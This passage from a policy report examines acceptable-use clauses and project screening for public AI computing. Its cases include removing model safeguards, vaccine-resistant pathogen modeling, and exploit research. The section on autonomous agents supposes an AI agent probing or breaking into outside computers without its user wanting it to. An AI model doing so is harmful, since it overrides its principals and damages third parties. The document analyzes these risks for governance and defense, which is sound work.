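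One policy, the C3+3 user policy for INL machines, does single out AI models. It bars models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including those with open weights, on devices that the Energy Department owns. Staff can apply this rule in seconds. But it is based on who made the model, so a researcher could still strip the safeguards from an equally capable model by another company.

**Generating hazardous biological designs.** The weapons clauses at Oak Ridge and NLR probably cover a user who asks a model to design a pathogen for an attack, but probably not Request A, whose purpose is medical. The policy that fits Request A best has no weapons clause. It belongs to CLIMB (2025), a British cloud service for microbial genomics that lists "pathogen genomics and surveillance" as a permitted use. For "controversial or sensitive materials", CLIMB expects approval from the home institution's governance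 and ethics committees, in consultation with its own management. That would send Request A to somebody who can judge it, as long as somebody first recognizes it as sensitive, a word CLIMB doesn't define.

**Security research on software flaws.** The rules are too strict for this research. Oak Ridge, NLR, Idaho and NERSC all forbid users from intentionally introducing or using malicious software, and none makes an exception for research. The security group in Request B could ask a model to look for flaws in code. But the group would arguably break the rule if it then wrote a working exploit and ran it against its own copy of the program, which is often the only way to show that a flaw is real.

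Operators could adapt wording from the San Diego Supercomputer Center's *TSCC COMPLIANCE Acceptable Use Policy for CUI/CAD*, written for a cluster that holds sensitive government and research data. It bars network scanners and exploitation tools "unless explicitly authorized for the project". But it also bars penetration testing and scanning, with no exception, so a project could get permission to install a tool but not to run it.

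**Autonomous agents acting on outside systems.** An AI agent running on a public machine might probe or break into an outside computer, perhaps without its user wanting it to. ACCESS forbids users from letting "automated processes not initiated by you" use their accounts with resource providers. An agent that the user started is therefore allowed, but it is unclear whether helper agents that it starts are too. The ban on unlawful purposes may also fail to cover attacks the user didn't intend, because the user's purpose was lawful.

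An operator needs both a ban on attacking outside systems and a rule that an agent's acts count as the user's. NLR, Idaho and NERSC forbid users to disrupt services "at other sites", while Oak Ridge's equivalent covers only its own systems. CLIMB treats violations against external systems as violations of its own policy. Under these rules alone, users could still argue that the agent did it. RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, from Purdue University's computing center, prevents this by holding users accountable for an agent's acts "exactly as if you had typed it yourself". NERSC's guidance on coding tools likewise makes users responsible for "external network activity performed by or through the agent".

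The University of Arizona goes further and prohibits autonomous workflows, in which an agent keeps acting without a person approving each action. A shorter version, *Agentic AI*, still allows an agent to execute commands that the user has reviewed and approved. The ban should prevent many accidents, but it also stops an agent from editing code, running it, checking the result and trying again on its own, which is much of what makes agents useful. NERSC suggests a better compromise, which is to let the agent work without approval prompts inside a container (a sealed-off software environment) with network access disabled. The agent then has little chance of attacking anyone else's computer. NERSC only recommends this, but an operator worried about outside systems could require it.

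### Broad bans and narrow lists

An operator could try to cover all these cases with one broad rule. NERSC bars "any military or defense end use or application". The *General Terms of Use* for HPC Vega, a supercomputer in Slovenia, requires an "exclusive focus on civil applications". The *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026), for a Bulgarian supercomputer, bars the "design, development, or analysis of weapons", along with military systems and dual-use applications intended for the military.

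Broad rules are hard to evade through clever wording, and they don't need an update for every new technology. But whether work is "military" is a poor test of whether it is dangerous. NCCS runs a machine at Oak Ridge that supports Air Force weather work, under rules that include the usual weapons clause. NERSC's ban would shut that machine down, although weather forecasting is harmless. Request A is entirely civilian and would pass at all three centers with broad bans. The word "analysis" in Kolev's version also causes a problem, because people who develop treatments for nerve agents have to analyze them.

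NERSC has an even broader power to withhold access "for any reason" at its sole discretion, so it hardly needs a list of prohibited uses. But applicants can't tell from such a broad clause what to avoid, and two staff members could treat the same project differently.

Narrow lists of prohibited uses tell researchers in advance what is banned and make reviewers more likely to reach the same decision. But they go out of date, as the weapons clause has, and researchers may assume that anything not on the list is allowed.

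Banning a use by mistake can end a good project, while requiring approval unnecessarily usually causes some delay and annoyance. So it makes sense to keep outright bans narrow and make the rules that trigger a review broader. For example, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans handling extremist material with intent to radicalize anyone, but lets researchers with a legitimate need get written permission in advance from a research ethics committee.

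### A redrafted weapons clause

The following clause is invented. It starts from the wording at Oak Ridge and NLR and applies Bristol's approach to AI models.

> Users must not use the system to design, develop or produce nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Users must get the operator's written approval before training, modifying or running a model on the system if they know, or should reasonably expect, that the model or its outputs would help someone make such a weapon substantially more than freely available models and publications already do. This includes removing a model's safeguards, and applies even when the purpose is defensive. The operator will not refuse approval merely because a project studies weapons, dangerous organisms or unsafe models. If a project unexpectedly produces a model or output that would require approval under this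 policy, the principal investigator must keep it within the project team and tell the operator within two working days. Withholding it for this reason does not breach any duty to publish under this policy.

"Use the system to design" replaces "store, manipulate, or remotely access", so the ban now covers an activity, regardless of the data involved. The rule against classified information should stay, in a separate clause. The word "radiological" comes from NLR. The ban omits "analysis" so that it doesn't block people working on treatments and detectors.

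The phrase "train, modify or run" covers the main things a researcher can do with a model. A ban on training alone would not cover fine-tuning, and a ban on training and fine-tuning would still let someone bring a dangerous model and ask it questions.

"Know, or should reasonably expect" is a compromise. A clause limited to people who intend harm would again not cover Request A. Oak Ridge's "strictly responsible for knowing" is too broad, because a researcher could be blamed for something that nobody in the field foresaw.

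The comparison with "freely available models and publications" keeps the clause from covering every chatbot that can explain a chemistry textbook. The team in Request C could study the internals of a large open model, or switch off the refusals of a weak one, without special approval. It would need approval to switch off the refusals of a model if they were holding back substantial help with weapons. But the comparison changes whenever somebody releases a better open model, and a researcher and an operator may disagree in good faith about what counts as "substantially". The operator could attach a list of examples and revise it as models improve. LUMI already attaches its export restrictions as an annex and can amend its terms with two weeks' notice, whereas ACCESS asks users to accept its policy again only once a year.

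The phrase "even when the purpose is defensive" makes clear that the policy covers defensive work, because a biologist would otherwise stop reading at "weapon". To balance this, the operator promises not to refuse a project merely for its subject. The word "merely" lets the operator refuse for a better reason, such as a plan to post the finished model online.

Researchers still have to notice that the clause applies to them. But it is about what a model could do in anybody's hands, so an honest biologist is much more likely to judge this correctly. The two-working-day limit is arbitrary, and an operator whose staff don't answer email on weekends may prefer to give a telephone number.

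The clause does not cover software flaws, because adding "cyber weapons" to the list would recreate the problem in Request B. It would be better to add a separate exception to the malicious-software ban that lets users write and run exploit code if the approved project describes it, the code stays in an isolated environment, and the users have permission to test the target.

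## Screening projects and the people behind them

An acceptable-use policy works only if researchers notice that a rule applies to them. In screening, the operator itself checks what a project will do and who will do it before opening any accounts. US programs already screen every request, mostly to see whether the project needs the computing and can use it well. Since 2025, they have also looked more closely at researchers' ties to organizations and countries. They give much less attention to what others could do with the results.

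### A NAIRR request, step by step

Suppose the biologist in Request A applies to the NAIRR Pilot for computing time to train the protein model. The biologist writes up to three pages in four required parts: the scientific goal, an estimate of the computing and storage needed, the help the team needs from staff, and the team's readiness.

Reviewers work in monthly batches, and a request has to arrive by the 15th to be included in that month's batch, according to *NAIRR Program*, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) page about the call. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a set of slides for applicants, describes the later steps. At least two reviewers read each proposal, and the projects they select go to a matching committee that includes a representative of every resource provider. The committee assigns each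 project to a machine or service and may change the amount. Applicants hear within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks.

The reviewers judge each proposal on six criteria, which the pilot published with its first call in 2024:

- alignment with the focus of the call
- readiness, and potential for near-term progress
- feasibility of the technical approach
- need for the computing resources on offer
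- the team's knowledge and experience of computing and data management
- the estimated computing and data requirements

The wording had changed only slightly by September 2025. None of the six criteria concerns misuse, and some would count in favor of a dangerous project. For example, a model that can reliably find vaccine-resistant mutations would meet the feasibility criterion. The pilot's current focus areas include creating open-source models, so promising to publish the weights would probably help the biologist's application.

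The application comes closest to covering hazards in its support section, where applicants declare restrictions such as export-controlled code or personal health information. The operator can use these declarations to protect the code and data a project brings in, but not to judge whether its results could be harmful.

The matching committee could help, since a supplier may recognize a risky use of its own model. But applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to have their applications hidden from nongovernment partners. This is reasonable for someone studying a company's product who doesn't want the company to read the plan. It also means that companies may never see Request A or Request C.

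Reviewers check the arithmetic closely. Michael and Middelkoop compare the reviewer's job to grading a math problem and give examples of good estimates. In one that they label "excellent", a community website's team requests about $16,000 of OpenAI's GPT-4o over a year to answer queries from around a million users a month. The monthly total is $40 too low, an error a reviewer should have caught. The estimate covers how many tokens the users will need but not what they may ask for, and none of them will appear on the list of team members.

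Start-up requests and "Deep Partnerships" are reviewed outside the monthly cycle, so an operator that adds a hazard check only to that cycle would miss both. A start-up request gives a team one resource for up to three months. The applicant fills in an online form, with an optional one-page description, and reviewers answer within two weeks. In a Deep Partnership, a company works directly with selected projects, and the review varies by partnership.

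### Why the size of a request is a poor guide

ACCESS, the other NSF program that allocates computing time, handles requests of four sizes. The bigger the request, the more the applicant has to write and the more closely reviewers read it.

| Size of request | What the applicant writes | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | An abstract | Continual, usually within two weeks |
| Discover | One page | Continual, usually within two weeks |
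| Accelerate | Three to five pages | Members of the review committee, usually within two weeks |
| Maximize | A full proposal | The whole committee, twice a year |

ACCESS judges requests of every size by the same criteria: suitable methods, a sound research plan, efficient use of the machine, and a good fit with any grant that pays for the work. These criteria don't cover misuse either.

Scaling review to the size of the request makes sense for preventing waste, because a badly planned Maximize project can use up time that dozens of other teams wanted. It works poorly for hazard, as it would have in the Task Force's plan, because someone who wants to strip the refusals from an open model might need only an Explore request and an abstract. Graduate students can lead projects only at the two smallest sizes, so the least experienced investigators get the lightest review. A researcher with several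 grants can also have a separate project for each, and no single request would then show the whole effort. For hosted access, the amount requested is an even weaker guide to hazard, since one useful answer from a model could matter more than a million routine ones.

A very large computing request in biology still deserves a second look, because training a large new model takes a lot of computing. But small requests should go through the hazard check too.

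ACCESS also doesn't review a project's intellectual merit if the project has a grant that went through merit review elsewhere. This is safe for dual-use requests only if funders have already considered misuse, and an operator shouldn't assume that they have. Congress gave NSF until August 2024 to have applicants describe foreseeable risks to society, or state that none are apparent, according to PolicyRisk's *§19052 Research ethics*. But NSF was still collecting comments on how to do this in December 2024, according to the American Educational Research Association (AERA 2024), which submitted its own. NSF's 2026 draft of its proposal guide replaces the term "Dual Use Research of Concern" with "Dangerous Gain of Function", according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, whereas Request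 A produces a model.

Two features of ACCESS would be useful in a hazard check. Teams with one of the three smaller allocations get at most half of their credits at the start and must file a progress report to get the rest, so staff can review the project again halfway through. Teams must also exchange their credits for time on a particular machine, and the resource provider can decline if the work isn't appropriate for that machine.

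ACCESS's confidentiality rule would also get in the way. ACCESS shares requests only among the investigators, reviewers, staff, resource providers and NSF, and needs the principal investigator's permission to show them to anyone else. Staff who wanted to ask the biologist's university about Request A would have to ask the biologist first. Permission is easier to get if staff ask every applicant for it on the application form, where the question doesn't look like an accusation.

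### Britain keeps security questions out of the score

Britain's equivalent of NAIRR is the AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer. The application form for the resource's open access route, run by UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder), has scored questions and a section of unscored project details. The unscored section covers "trusted research and innovation", Britain's term for keeping international collaboration secure. This is mainly a check on partners, since UKRI's principles call for projects to do due diligence on their collaborators in Britain and abroad. The clearest rule on harmful results is in the University of Bristol's terms for Isambard-AI, which put the burden on the researcher's institution.

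In a June 2025 call for Isambard-AI, the UK government invited projects on AI for biosciences and AI for defense and national security, and said an independent panel of AI researchers would judge them quickly. Request A would have fitted this call well, but AI researchers are likely to know much more about training a protein model than about which viral mutations are dangerous.

The practice of judging hazard separately from scoring is worth copying. If hazard were one more score in the total, excellent science could outweigh a serious danger, and a vague worry could cause a good project to be rejected without anyone having to explain it. A separate decision avoids both problems if someone qualified makes it.

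### Checking the people

Both NAIRR and ACCESS require an institutional email address, which shows that an organization knows the person and keeps out impostors who make little effort. At ACCESS, the address must match the organization the user lists. A mismatch for even one team member blocks every new request from the project, including extensions.

Most of the vetting then falls to the principal investigator. When investigators add a member, ACCESS takes this as their confirmation that the account belongs to the intended person. Investigators must also make sure that no member is under a research-security prohibition from NSF or another federal agency. A professor can easily confirm that a student is real, but may never have looked at a government list of barred organizations.

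Since October 2025, there have been five such lists to look at. To comply with NSF policy, ACCESS (2025) announced that users must not be "associated with" anything on them:

- the list of countries that the United States designates as state sponsors of terrorism
- the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to certain foreign organizations and people
- Executive Order 14032 of June 2021, which bars Americans from investing in certain Chinese defense and surveillance companies
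- the Defense Department's 1260H list of Chinese military companies
- the Defense Department's 1286 list, which covers foreign institutions that it considers a risk to US research

ACCESS has been closing the accounts of users who fail this test. Researchers who merely lack an affiliation, such as the retired and the self-employed, keep their allocations, but ACCESS won't renew, extend or add to them.

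NAIRR applicants also list the citizenship of everyone who needs an account, because some of the machines are at federal facilities with their own restrictions. US citizenship isn't generally required, but a team that qualifies for a university's machine may not qualify for a national laboratory's. The matching committee therefore has to consider who is on a team as well as what it wants to compute.

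### Affiliation and conduct

Checks on affiliation are fast, and two staff members will usually reach the same answer. They also address the legitimate concern that a foreign military could get free computing through a friendly professor.

The checks in this section do little about most dual-use requests. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that a scientist at the Army's own biodefense laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. That scientist would have passed every check, as would the biologist in Request A.

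These checks also exclude people who pose no danger. A retired virologist can't join an ACCESS project even as a collaborator, although a team may need a virologist to notice a hazard. The phrase "associated with" is also vague, and ACCESS doesn't define it in its notice. It clearly covers a current employee of a listed company, but it may or may not cover a doctoral student in Ohio who took a first degree at a listed university or holds a passport from a listed country. A nervous investigator may leave such people off the team, and nobody would count those exclusions because they wouldn't appear in any request.

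Conduct means what somebody has done, such as breaking a rule, drifting from the approved project or refusing to answer a reasonable question. It is a fairer basis for suspicion because people can control it. ACCESS already collects some evidence of conduct by requiring investigators to explain significant deviations from their plans in a final report. But past conduct doesn't help staff assess newcomers, who have no record, or identify wrongdoers careful enough to keep a clean one. Staff who interpret "conduct" loosely may also treat gossip as evidence.

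An operator under NSF has to apply the lists anyway, but it should treat them as a test of who is eligible, not as evidence of how dangerous a project is. A famous or foreign name shouldn't change the questions it asks about the project, though a bad record is a good reason to ask more. Before closing an account, the operator should tell the user which list is involved, since names get confused and people change jobs.

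### What happens when researchers have to think about harm

The most useful trial of project screening took place at Stanford University, which set up an Ethics and Society Review in 2020 and made it a condition of grants from its AI institute. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year. Applicants wrote at least a page on how their project could harm society, particular groups or the wider world, and how they would address those harms in its design. The institute judged scientific merit first and sent on only the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two faculty members on the review panel read each proposal and rated their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel met to discuss the most worrying ones. The panel then cleared each project or asked the researchers to respond. The institute made the final decision, but it released no money until the review was over.

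The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six large and 35 small. It asked for a response on all six large ones and 10 of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. Researchers brought up dual use in 10 of the 35 small proposals, and panelists brought it up in eight. In 26 of the 35, panelists raised an issue that the researchers had missed.

One team proposed AI models for interpreting remote-sensing data in sustainability work, and pointed out that authoritarian governments could use them for surveillance. The team argued that such governments already had better data. The panelists replied that this was an assumption, and that the team had named a danger without doing anything to prevent it. They made suggestions and cleared the project without asking for a reply. An operator could handle many dual-use requests this way, by approving them with suggestions and not requiring a response.

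A later case is closer to Request A. Stanford HAI (2024) reports that specific examples in the application form helped researchers realize that somebody could use their planned algorithm, which would predict the toxicity of new chemicals, to develop poisons. They promised to publicize the proper uses and monitor the actual ones, but the panel wanted more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for advice. This led the panel to write a framework on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

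The survey results are encouraging but may overstate the review's effect. Of the researchers who answered, 58 percent said that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. But only four of the 16 whom the evaluators interviewed could name a concrete change. The evaluation had no comparison group, and a few participants had applied because of the review, so they may have cared about ethics more than most. In the end, the panel was willing to support every project. That could mean that discussion fixed every problem or that no truly dangerous project came in, so it is unclear how well such a panel would handle a dangerous one.

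Stanford's method would also be hard to scale up. Each of the 35 small proposals had two readers from a panel of 15, so each panelist read about five. At that rate, reading each of the NAIRR pilot's 800 projects twice would take more than 300 professors.

The other lesson from Stanford is that a broad question flags most projects. By late 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals, and Stanford HAI counted "motivated misuse" as a risk in 61 percent of the AI institute's projects. The high share is unsurprising because the category includes uses such as surveillance, and almost any capable tool can help with something harmful. But an operator that referred 61 percent of requests to a committee would be doing very little screening.

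Relying on applicants to identify problems has the opposite weakness, because they can overlook many of them. Applicants for European Union research grants fill in an ethics checklist with entries for dual use and misuse, and independent experts then look for anything they missed. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) compared the issues each group identified in 4,936 proposals that the experts had approved only with conditions. Applicants had identified about 8,000 and the experts about 18,300. In the physical sciences and engineering, which included information science, the experts found more than three times as many as the applicants.

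This overstates the gap, because the study left out proposals that the experts had cleared without conditions, where applicants presumably did better. Most of the issues also concerned matters like personal data and work outside the EU, so the figures are weak evidence about dual use in particular. But applicants had a familiar incentive not to declare an issue, because declaring one meant writing an extra annex about it.

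Timing matters too. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed rejected or withdrawn papers that reviewers at a major AI conference had flagged for ethics. In 83 percent of 446 resubmissions, the authors had not changed the methods or procedures that caused the concern. (The study would miss any project abandoned because of a flag, so the true effect of flagging may be larger.) The experiments are usually over by the time a paper reaches a conference. When a team requests computing, it has often chosen its question and data, but it hasn't trained the model yet and needs the operator's approval.

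Nishi and colleagues also warn that when a paper moves to another conference, the new reviewers may not learn of the earlier concern or raise it themselves. They recommend that authors disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit. Computing programs could miss concerns in the same way, since a researcher whom NAIRR turns down can apply to ACCESS, and they could easily ask applicants for the same disclosure.

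### A short questionnaire

Several of Stanford's researchers complained that the prompt was too open. One engineer said it was hard to "poke holes in your own story" and wanted specific questions. Most questions in the invented questionnaire below are therefore about facts, since "Will you train on viral sequences?" has a clearer answer than "Is your research dual-use?"

1. Will the project train, modify or run a model to predict or design the properties of viruses, other pathogens, toxins or toxic chemicals?
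2. Will it look for or exploit software flaws, or let an AI agent act on computers outside this system?
3. Will it remove or weaken a model's safeguards, or study how to?
4. What will the project produce that others could reuse, such as weights, data or code, and who will get it?
5. Who besides the listed team will be able to use the computing or the model, for example through a website?
6. Has a funder, safety committee, model supplier or other computing program reviewed this project for misuse, refused it or set conditions? May we contact them?

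Applicants who answer yes to any of the first three questions add a few sentences of explanation, leaving out dangerous details. NAIRR already warns applicants not to include proprietary information, because staff at many sites read the proposals. Instructions for making a toxin should be treated with at least as much care.

The form should take most applicants about five minutes. A staff member reads every one alongside the project description, because a missing "yes" may be an honest mistake, and then sorts the request into one of three groups:

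- **Approve.** The answers show no plausible route to serious harm, or the project matches a published example of routine work. The hazard check ends there.
- **Ask.** One or two missing facts would settle the matter. Staff ask for them and keep the request moving through scientific review in the meantime.
- **Refer.** There is a plausible route to serious harm, or staff can't judge whether there is. The request goes to people who can.

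Staff can sort a start-up request on the day it arrives. For the monthly cycle, it makes sense to follow Stanford and refer only projects that have passed scientific review, so that specialists don't spend time on projects that would fail it anyway. The referral then has to finish before the matching committee assigns a machine.

Request A should go straight to referral. The biologist answers yes to the first question and lists the weights as a product. Nobody on an ordinary computing staff can say how much those weights would help someone defeat a vaccine, and a follow-up question would not change that. Staff can still collect any earlier biosafety review while the request waits.

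Request B belongs under "ask". The security group answers yes to the second question, but finding flaws is a normal part of security work. Staff need to know whose software the group will test, where it will run any attack code, how it will report the flaws it finds, and whether the model's supplier has agreed. If the group will work on its own copies in an isolated environment and report flaws to the software's makers, the operator can approve. A plan to test live hospital systems would need at least a referral.

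Request C also starts under "ask", but staff only need to ask whether the team will turn off the model's refusals or publish a method for doing so. Staff can approve the request if the team only wants to read the model's internal computations. If the team wants to disable a strong model's refusals, the decision depends on what those refusals prevent, and the request should go to a specialist.

### How many requests a screen would catch

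Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose an operator receives 800 requests, about as many as the projects NSF has counted in the pilot so far, and 1 percent of them are hazardous. The screen flags 80 percent of the hazardous requests and 5 percent of the harmless ones, where flagging a request means that staff ask about it or refer it. It would then flag about 46 requests, of which about 40 would be harmless.

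There are then 8 hazardous requests and 792 harmless ones. The screen flags 6.4 of the hazardous requests (80 percent of 8) and 39.6 of the harmless ones (5 percent of 792). Staff therefore flag 46 requests, of which about 6, or about one in seven, are hazardous, and they miss 1 or 2 hazardous requests.

All of these rates are assumptions, and the results depend heavily on some of them. The table below also estimates the hours of work, assuming 15 minutes to read each of the 800 forms and 12 hours for each flagged request: three for correspondence, two for each of two specialists, and five for a one-hour meeting of five people. Many flagged requests would end after an email, so the estimates are on the high side.

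| Scenario | Hazardous requests | Flagged | Rightly flagged | Missed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 8 | 46 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 750 |
| Hazard rarer (0.1%) | 0.8 | 41 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 690 |
| Hazard more common (5%) | 40 | 70 | 32 | 8 | 1,040 |
| Narrow questions (catch 50%, wrongly flag 1%) | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 340 |
| Broad questions (catch 95%, wrongly flag 60%) | 8 | 483 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 5,990 |

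Under the starting assumptions, screening would take about 750 hours, less than half a year's work for one person, spread over the two and a half years or so that the pilot took to reach 800 projects. San Diego could handle that workload. Giving each of the 800 requests a 12-hour review would take 9,600 hours, and specialists would spend most of their time on projects like the crop-pest model.

Moving from narrow questions to the starting assumptions catches 2.4 more hazardous requests for about 410 extra hours, or 170 hours each. Broad questions, with a false-alarm rate close to Stanford's 61 percent, catch only 1.2 more and take about 4,400 extra hours for each. Even that much time would be worth spending if one of those requests could contribute to an epidemic, but broad questions would also hold up more than 470 harmless projects. Reviewers who find nothing wrong with 98 percent of the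 requests they see will probably stop reading carefully, and the 95 percent catch rate would soon fall.

The 80 percent catch rate may also be too high. In the European data, applicants identified only about 44 percent as many issues as the experts did. If the operator relied only on applicants' answers, and applicants caught hazards at that rate, it would miss 4 or 5 of the 8. This is the main reason to have staff read the project description too. An applicant who lies consistently in both the answers and the description would still get through.

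Even if the screen has an 80 percent chance of catching each of the 8 hazardous requests, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is about 83 percent. Still, only about one in 470 of the unflagged requests would be hazardous, compared with one in 100 before screening.

To estimate what share of hazardous requests its screening catches, an operator can ask outside specialists to write about 20 realistic hazardous applications and mix them in with the real ones, with the sponsor's agreement and without telling the staff who sort applications. It would learn less by rechecking approved requests, because a thorough review of 50 randomly chosen unflagged requests would have only about a one in ten chance of finding a hazardous one.

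## Sending hard cases to a review committee

An operator that needs a committee to review Request A, the protein model trained on viral sequences, could copy parts of the system for biology research in the United States. That system has two layers, although neither was designed for a project like Request A. In the first, local committees at research institutions apply rules for recombinant DNA experiments that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first set nearly 50 years ago. The second covers research that others could misuse.

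### Who sits on a biosafety committee

An institutional biosafety committee reviews certain experiments before they begin, mainly to prevent accidents. The current NIH Guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA or RNA that scientists have recombined or made artificially). They require a committee to have at least five members, who together know the science well enough to assess its dangers to health and the environment. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution.

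Two outsiders on a committee of five can't outvote the insiders. They probably help most by making the scientists explain a danger to someone from another field who doesn't depend on the institution for a salary.

A committee member who works on a project, expects to join it or has a direct financial interest in it may answer the other members' questions but may not help decide. This rule is easy to apply but fairly narrow. It doesn't cover a competitor who would like the project delayed, or a dean whose budget benefits from the grant.

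NIH is rewriting these rules. In August 2026, its *Request for Comment* (2026) set out a draft policy that would extend the committees' work to all biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins. According to NIH's side-by-side comparison (2026), one member can't currently approve an experiment on the committee's behalf, but the draft would let a single member or a small group approve some kinds of lower-risk work, such as experiments with well-characterized cell lines. Institutions would also have to use a standard template for minutes, keep the list of members on their websites and publish every incident report, even for minor incidents that they don't have to report to NIH.

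The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and the final policy would take effect six months after publication, so the current Guidelines will apply until at least April 2027. Neither version would send Request A to a committee, because training a protein model involves no DNA or RNA molecules and the draft covers only research "in laboratory settings".

### Two federal policies in two years

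The second layer of review deals with misuse and the most dangerous pathogens. The U.S. government issued its *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* in May 2024, and it took effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a revised or new policy within 120 days. The order was aimed at "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful. NIH stopped accepting applications for such research after May 7, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. In June, NIH moved to suspend or end its support for existing projects and refused to consider exceptions.

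The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, 2026, replaces the 2024 policy entirely. Agencies and universities then had to build the review system that it describes, by deadlines that run from the policy's date:

| Deadline | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
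| October 18, 2026 | Federal agencies | Set up a single national review body |
| November 17, 2026 | Federal agencies | Issue guidance to research institutions and list foreign "entities of concern" |
| January 16, 2027 | Research institutions | Set up a local review entity and train researchers |

Another passage in the policy gives agencies 180 days to produce their guidance, so some may treat January as the deadline. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the November date and keeps suspended projects on hold until NIH has its own requirements. An operator that receives a request related to one of these projects should ask NIH whether the suspension still applies.

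### A laboratory project goes through review

Suppose the biologist in Request A wants a federal grant for a follow-up experiment. The biologist would put some of the predicted mutations into a live virus and test whether antibodies from vaccinated people still stop it.

The biologist makes the first judgment. Under the 2026 policy, research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and could also have serious consequences for society. One of the outcomes is making a vaccine less effective. The government won't fund research that meets this definition. Research that only might lead to such an outcome counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research and can receive funding after a review. The biologist must attest in writing to whether the project fits either description. This experiment comes close to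 meeting the first definition and may meet it, since it would deliberately produce a vaccine-resistant virus.

If the biologist reports it as potential, they have to complete an initial analysis of risks and benefits with the institutional review entity, which the university names, before applying for the grant. The entity needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. The policy encourages universities to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee but doesn't require it. Members must have no conflict of interest with the research under review. That sounds stricter than the 2024 policy, which excluded people with a role in the project or a direct financial interest, but the new policy doesn't define a conflict.

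If the funder is interested in the project, the biologist and the review entity write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan has to change the experiment so that it won't become dangerous gain-of-function research, and add safeguards such as cybersecurity and limits on who can enter the laboratory. The biologist might replace the live virus with a pseudotyped one, a carrier that displays the mutated protein but can't spread. The experiment would still show whether the antibodies work.

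The funder sends the assessment and plan to the national review body. Its members are to include officials and experts in fields from microbiology to ethics and law enforcement, and intelligence agencies can tell them about relevant threats. The word "independent" in the body's official name slightly overstates its independence, because the funding agencies set it up. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, and the funder then decides.

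If the project goes ahead, the review entity checks at least once a year that the biologist is following the plan. If the work may have turned into dangerous gain-of-function research, the biologist must stop immediately and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours.

The 2024 policy differed in several ways that matter to somebody designing a committee:

| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
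|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Specified groups of pathogens and toxins, combined with listed outcomes | Any biological agent, combined with seven outcomes and serious possible consequences |
| Local review begins | After scientific review, if the funder is considering the project | Before the application goes in |
| Federal reviewer | The funding agency, or its department for the most dangerous pathogens | One national body |
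| Riskiest research | Could go ahead if the benefits justified the risks | Gets no federal money |
| Federal time limit, where practicable | 90 days | 90 days, or 30 for expedited cases |
| Appeal | Inside the institution | None |

The 2024 policy also gave institutions 90 days to send the funder a mitigation plan after deciding the research was in scope. The local and federal stages together could therefore take six months, twice as long as NAIRR applicants wait for a decision on their whole request.

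Even the 2024 policy allowed only limited appeals. Each institution had to let investigators challenge a finding that their research fell within the policy, and the funder had to consult the institution about disagreements before making its final decision. But the policy gave researchers no way to appeal a funder's refusal. The 2026 policy has no appeal step, though a university could presumably keep its own.

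### Research done only on a computer

Section 6.2.2 of the 2024 policy included voluntary guidance on "in silico" research, which takes place entirely on computers. It encouraged institutions to oversee this research, regardless of who funded it, if it could produce models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin. The institution would weigh the research's benefits against its risks, decide whether it should go ahead, and plan how to share the results and data responsibly.

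This describes Request A fairly well. The biologist could have argued that a model that ranks mutations doesn't "directly" enable anyone to design a virus, since a person still has to choose and combine the mutations. But the federal government encouraged universities to review projects like this one.

The government withdrew that encouragement along with the rest of the 2024 policy, and the 2026 policy doesn't restore it. Purely computational research is now "not prohibited" unless it involves an entity of concern, even if researchers use it to design new biological agents. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) presents the group as the administration's alternative to a funding ban. The group's stated job is to follow developments in the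 field, not to review applications like the biologist's.

The biologist could therefore lose federal money for making the mutated virus but keep it for training the model that predicts the mutations. This makes some sense because a list of mutations can't infect anyone, and the policy does apply to the step of making a computer-designed agent if a funding proposal includes it. But this mostly catches researchers who apply for federal money and describe their plans honestly, and someone who copied the biologist's model to cause harm would do neither.

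The exception for entities of concern is much stricter. If a collaborator did part of the modeling at a listed foreign institution, the same project would become ineligible for federal funding. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) explains that the 2024 policy already barred federal funding in seven countries, including China and Russia, for research in its two risk categories. It is unclear whether free time on an NSF-funded machine counts as federal funding here. The 2026 policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics and funding for research infrastructure. San Diego should ask NSF about this before a foreign collaborator's name appears on a biology request.

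Universities with federal life science funding still have to check all their life science research against the policy's definitions. Someone at the biologist's university should therefore look at Request A, if only to conclude that it is out of scope. The operator can ask for a copy of the written assessment.

### How well biological review works

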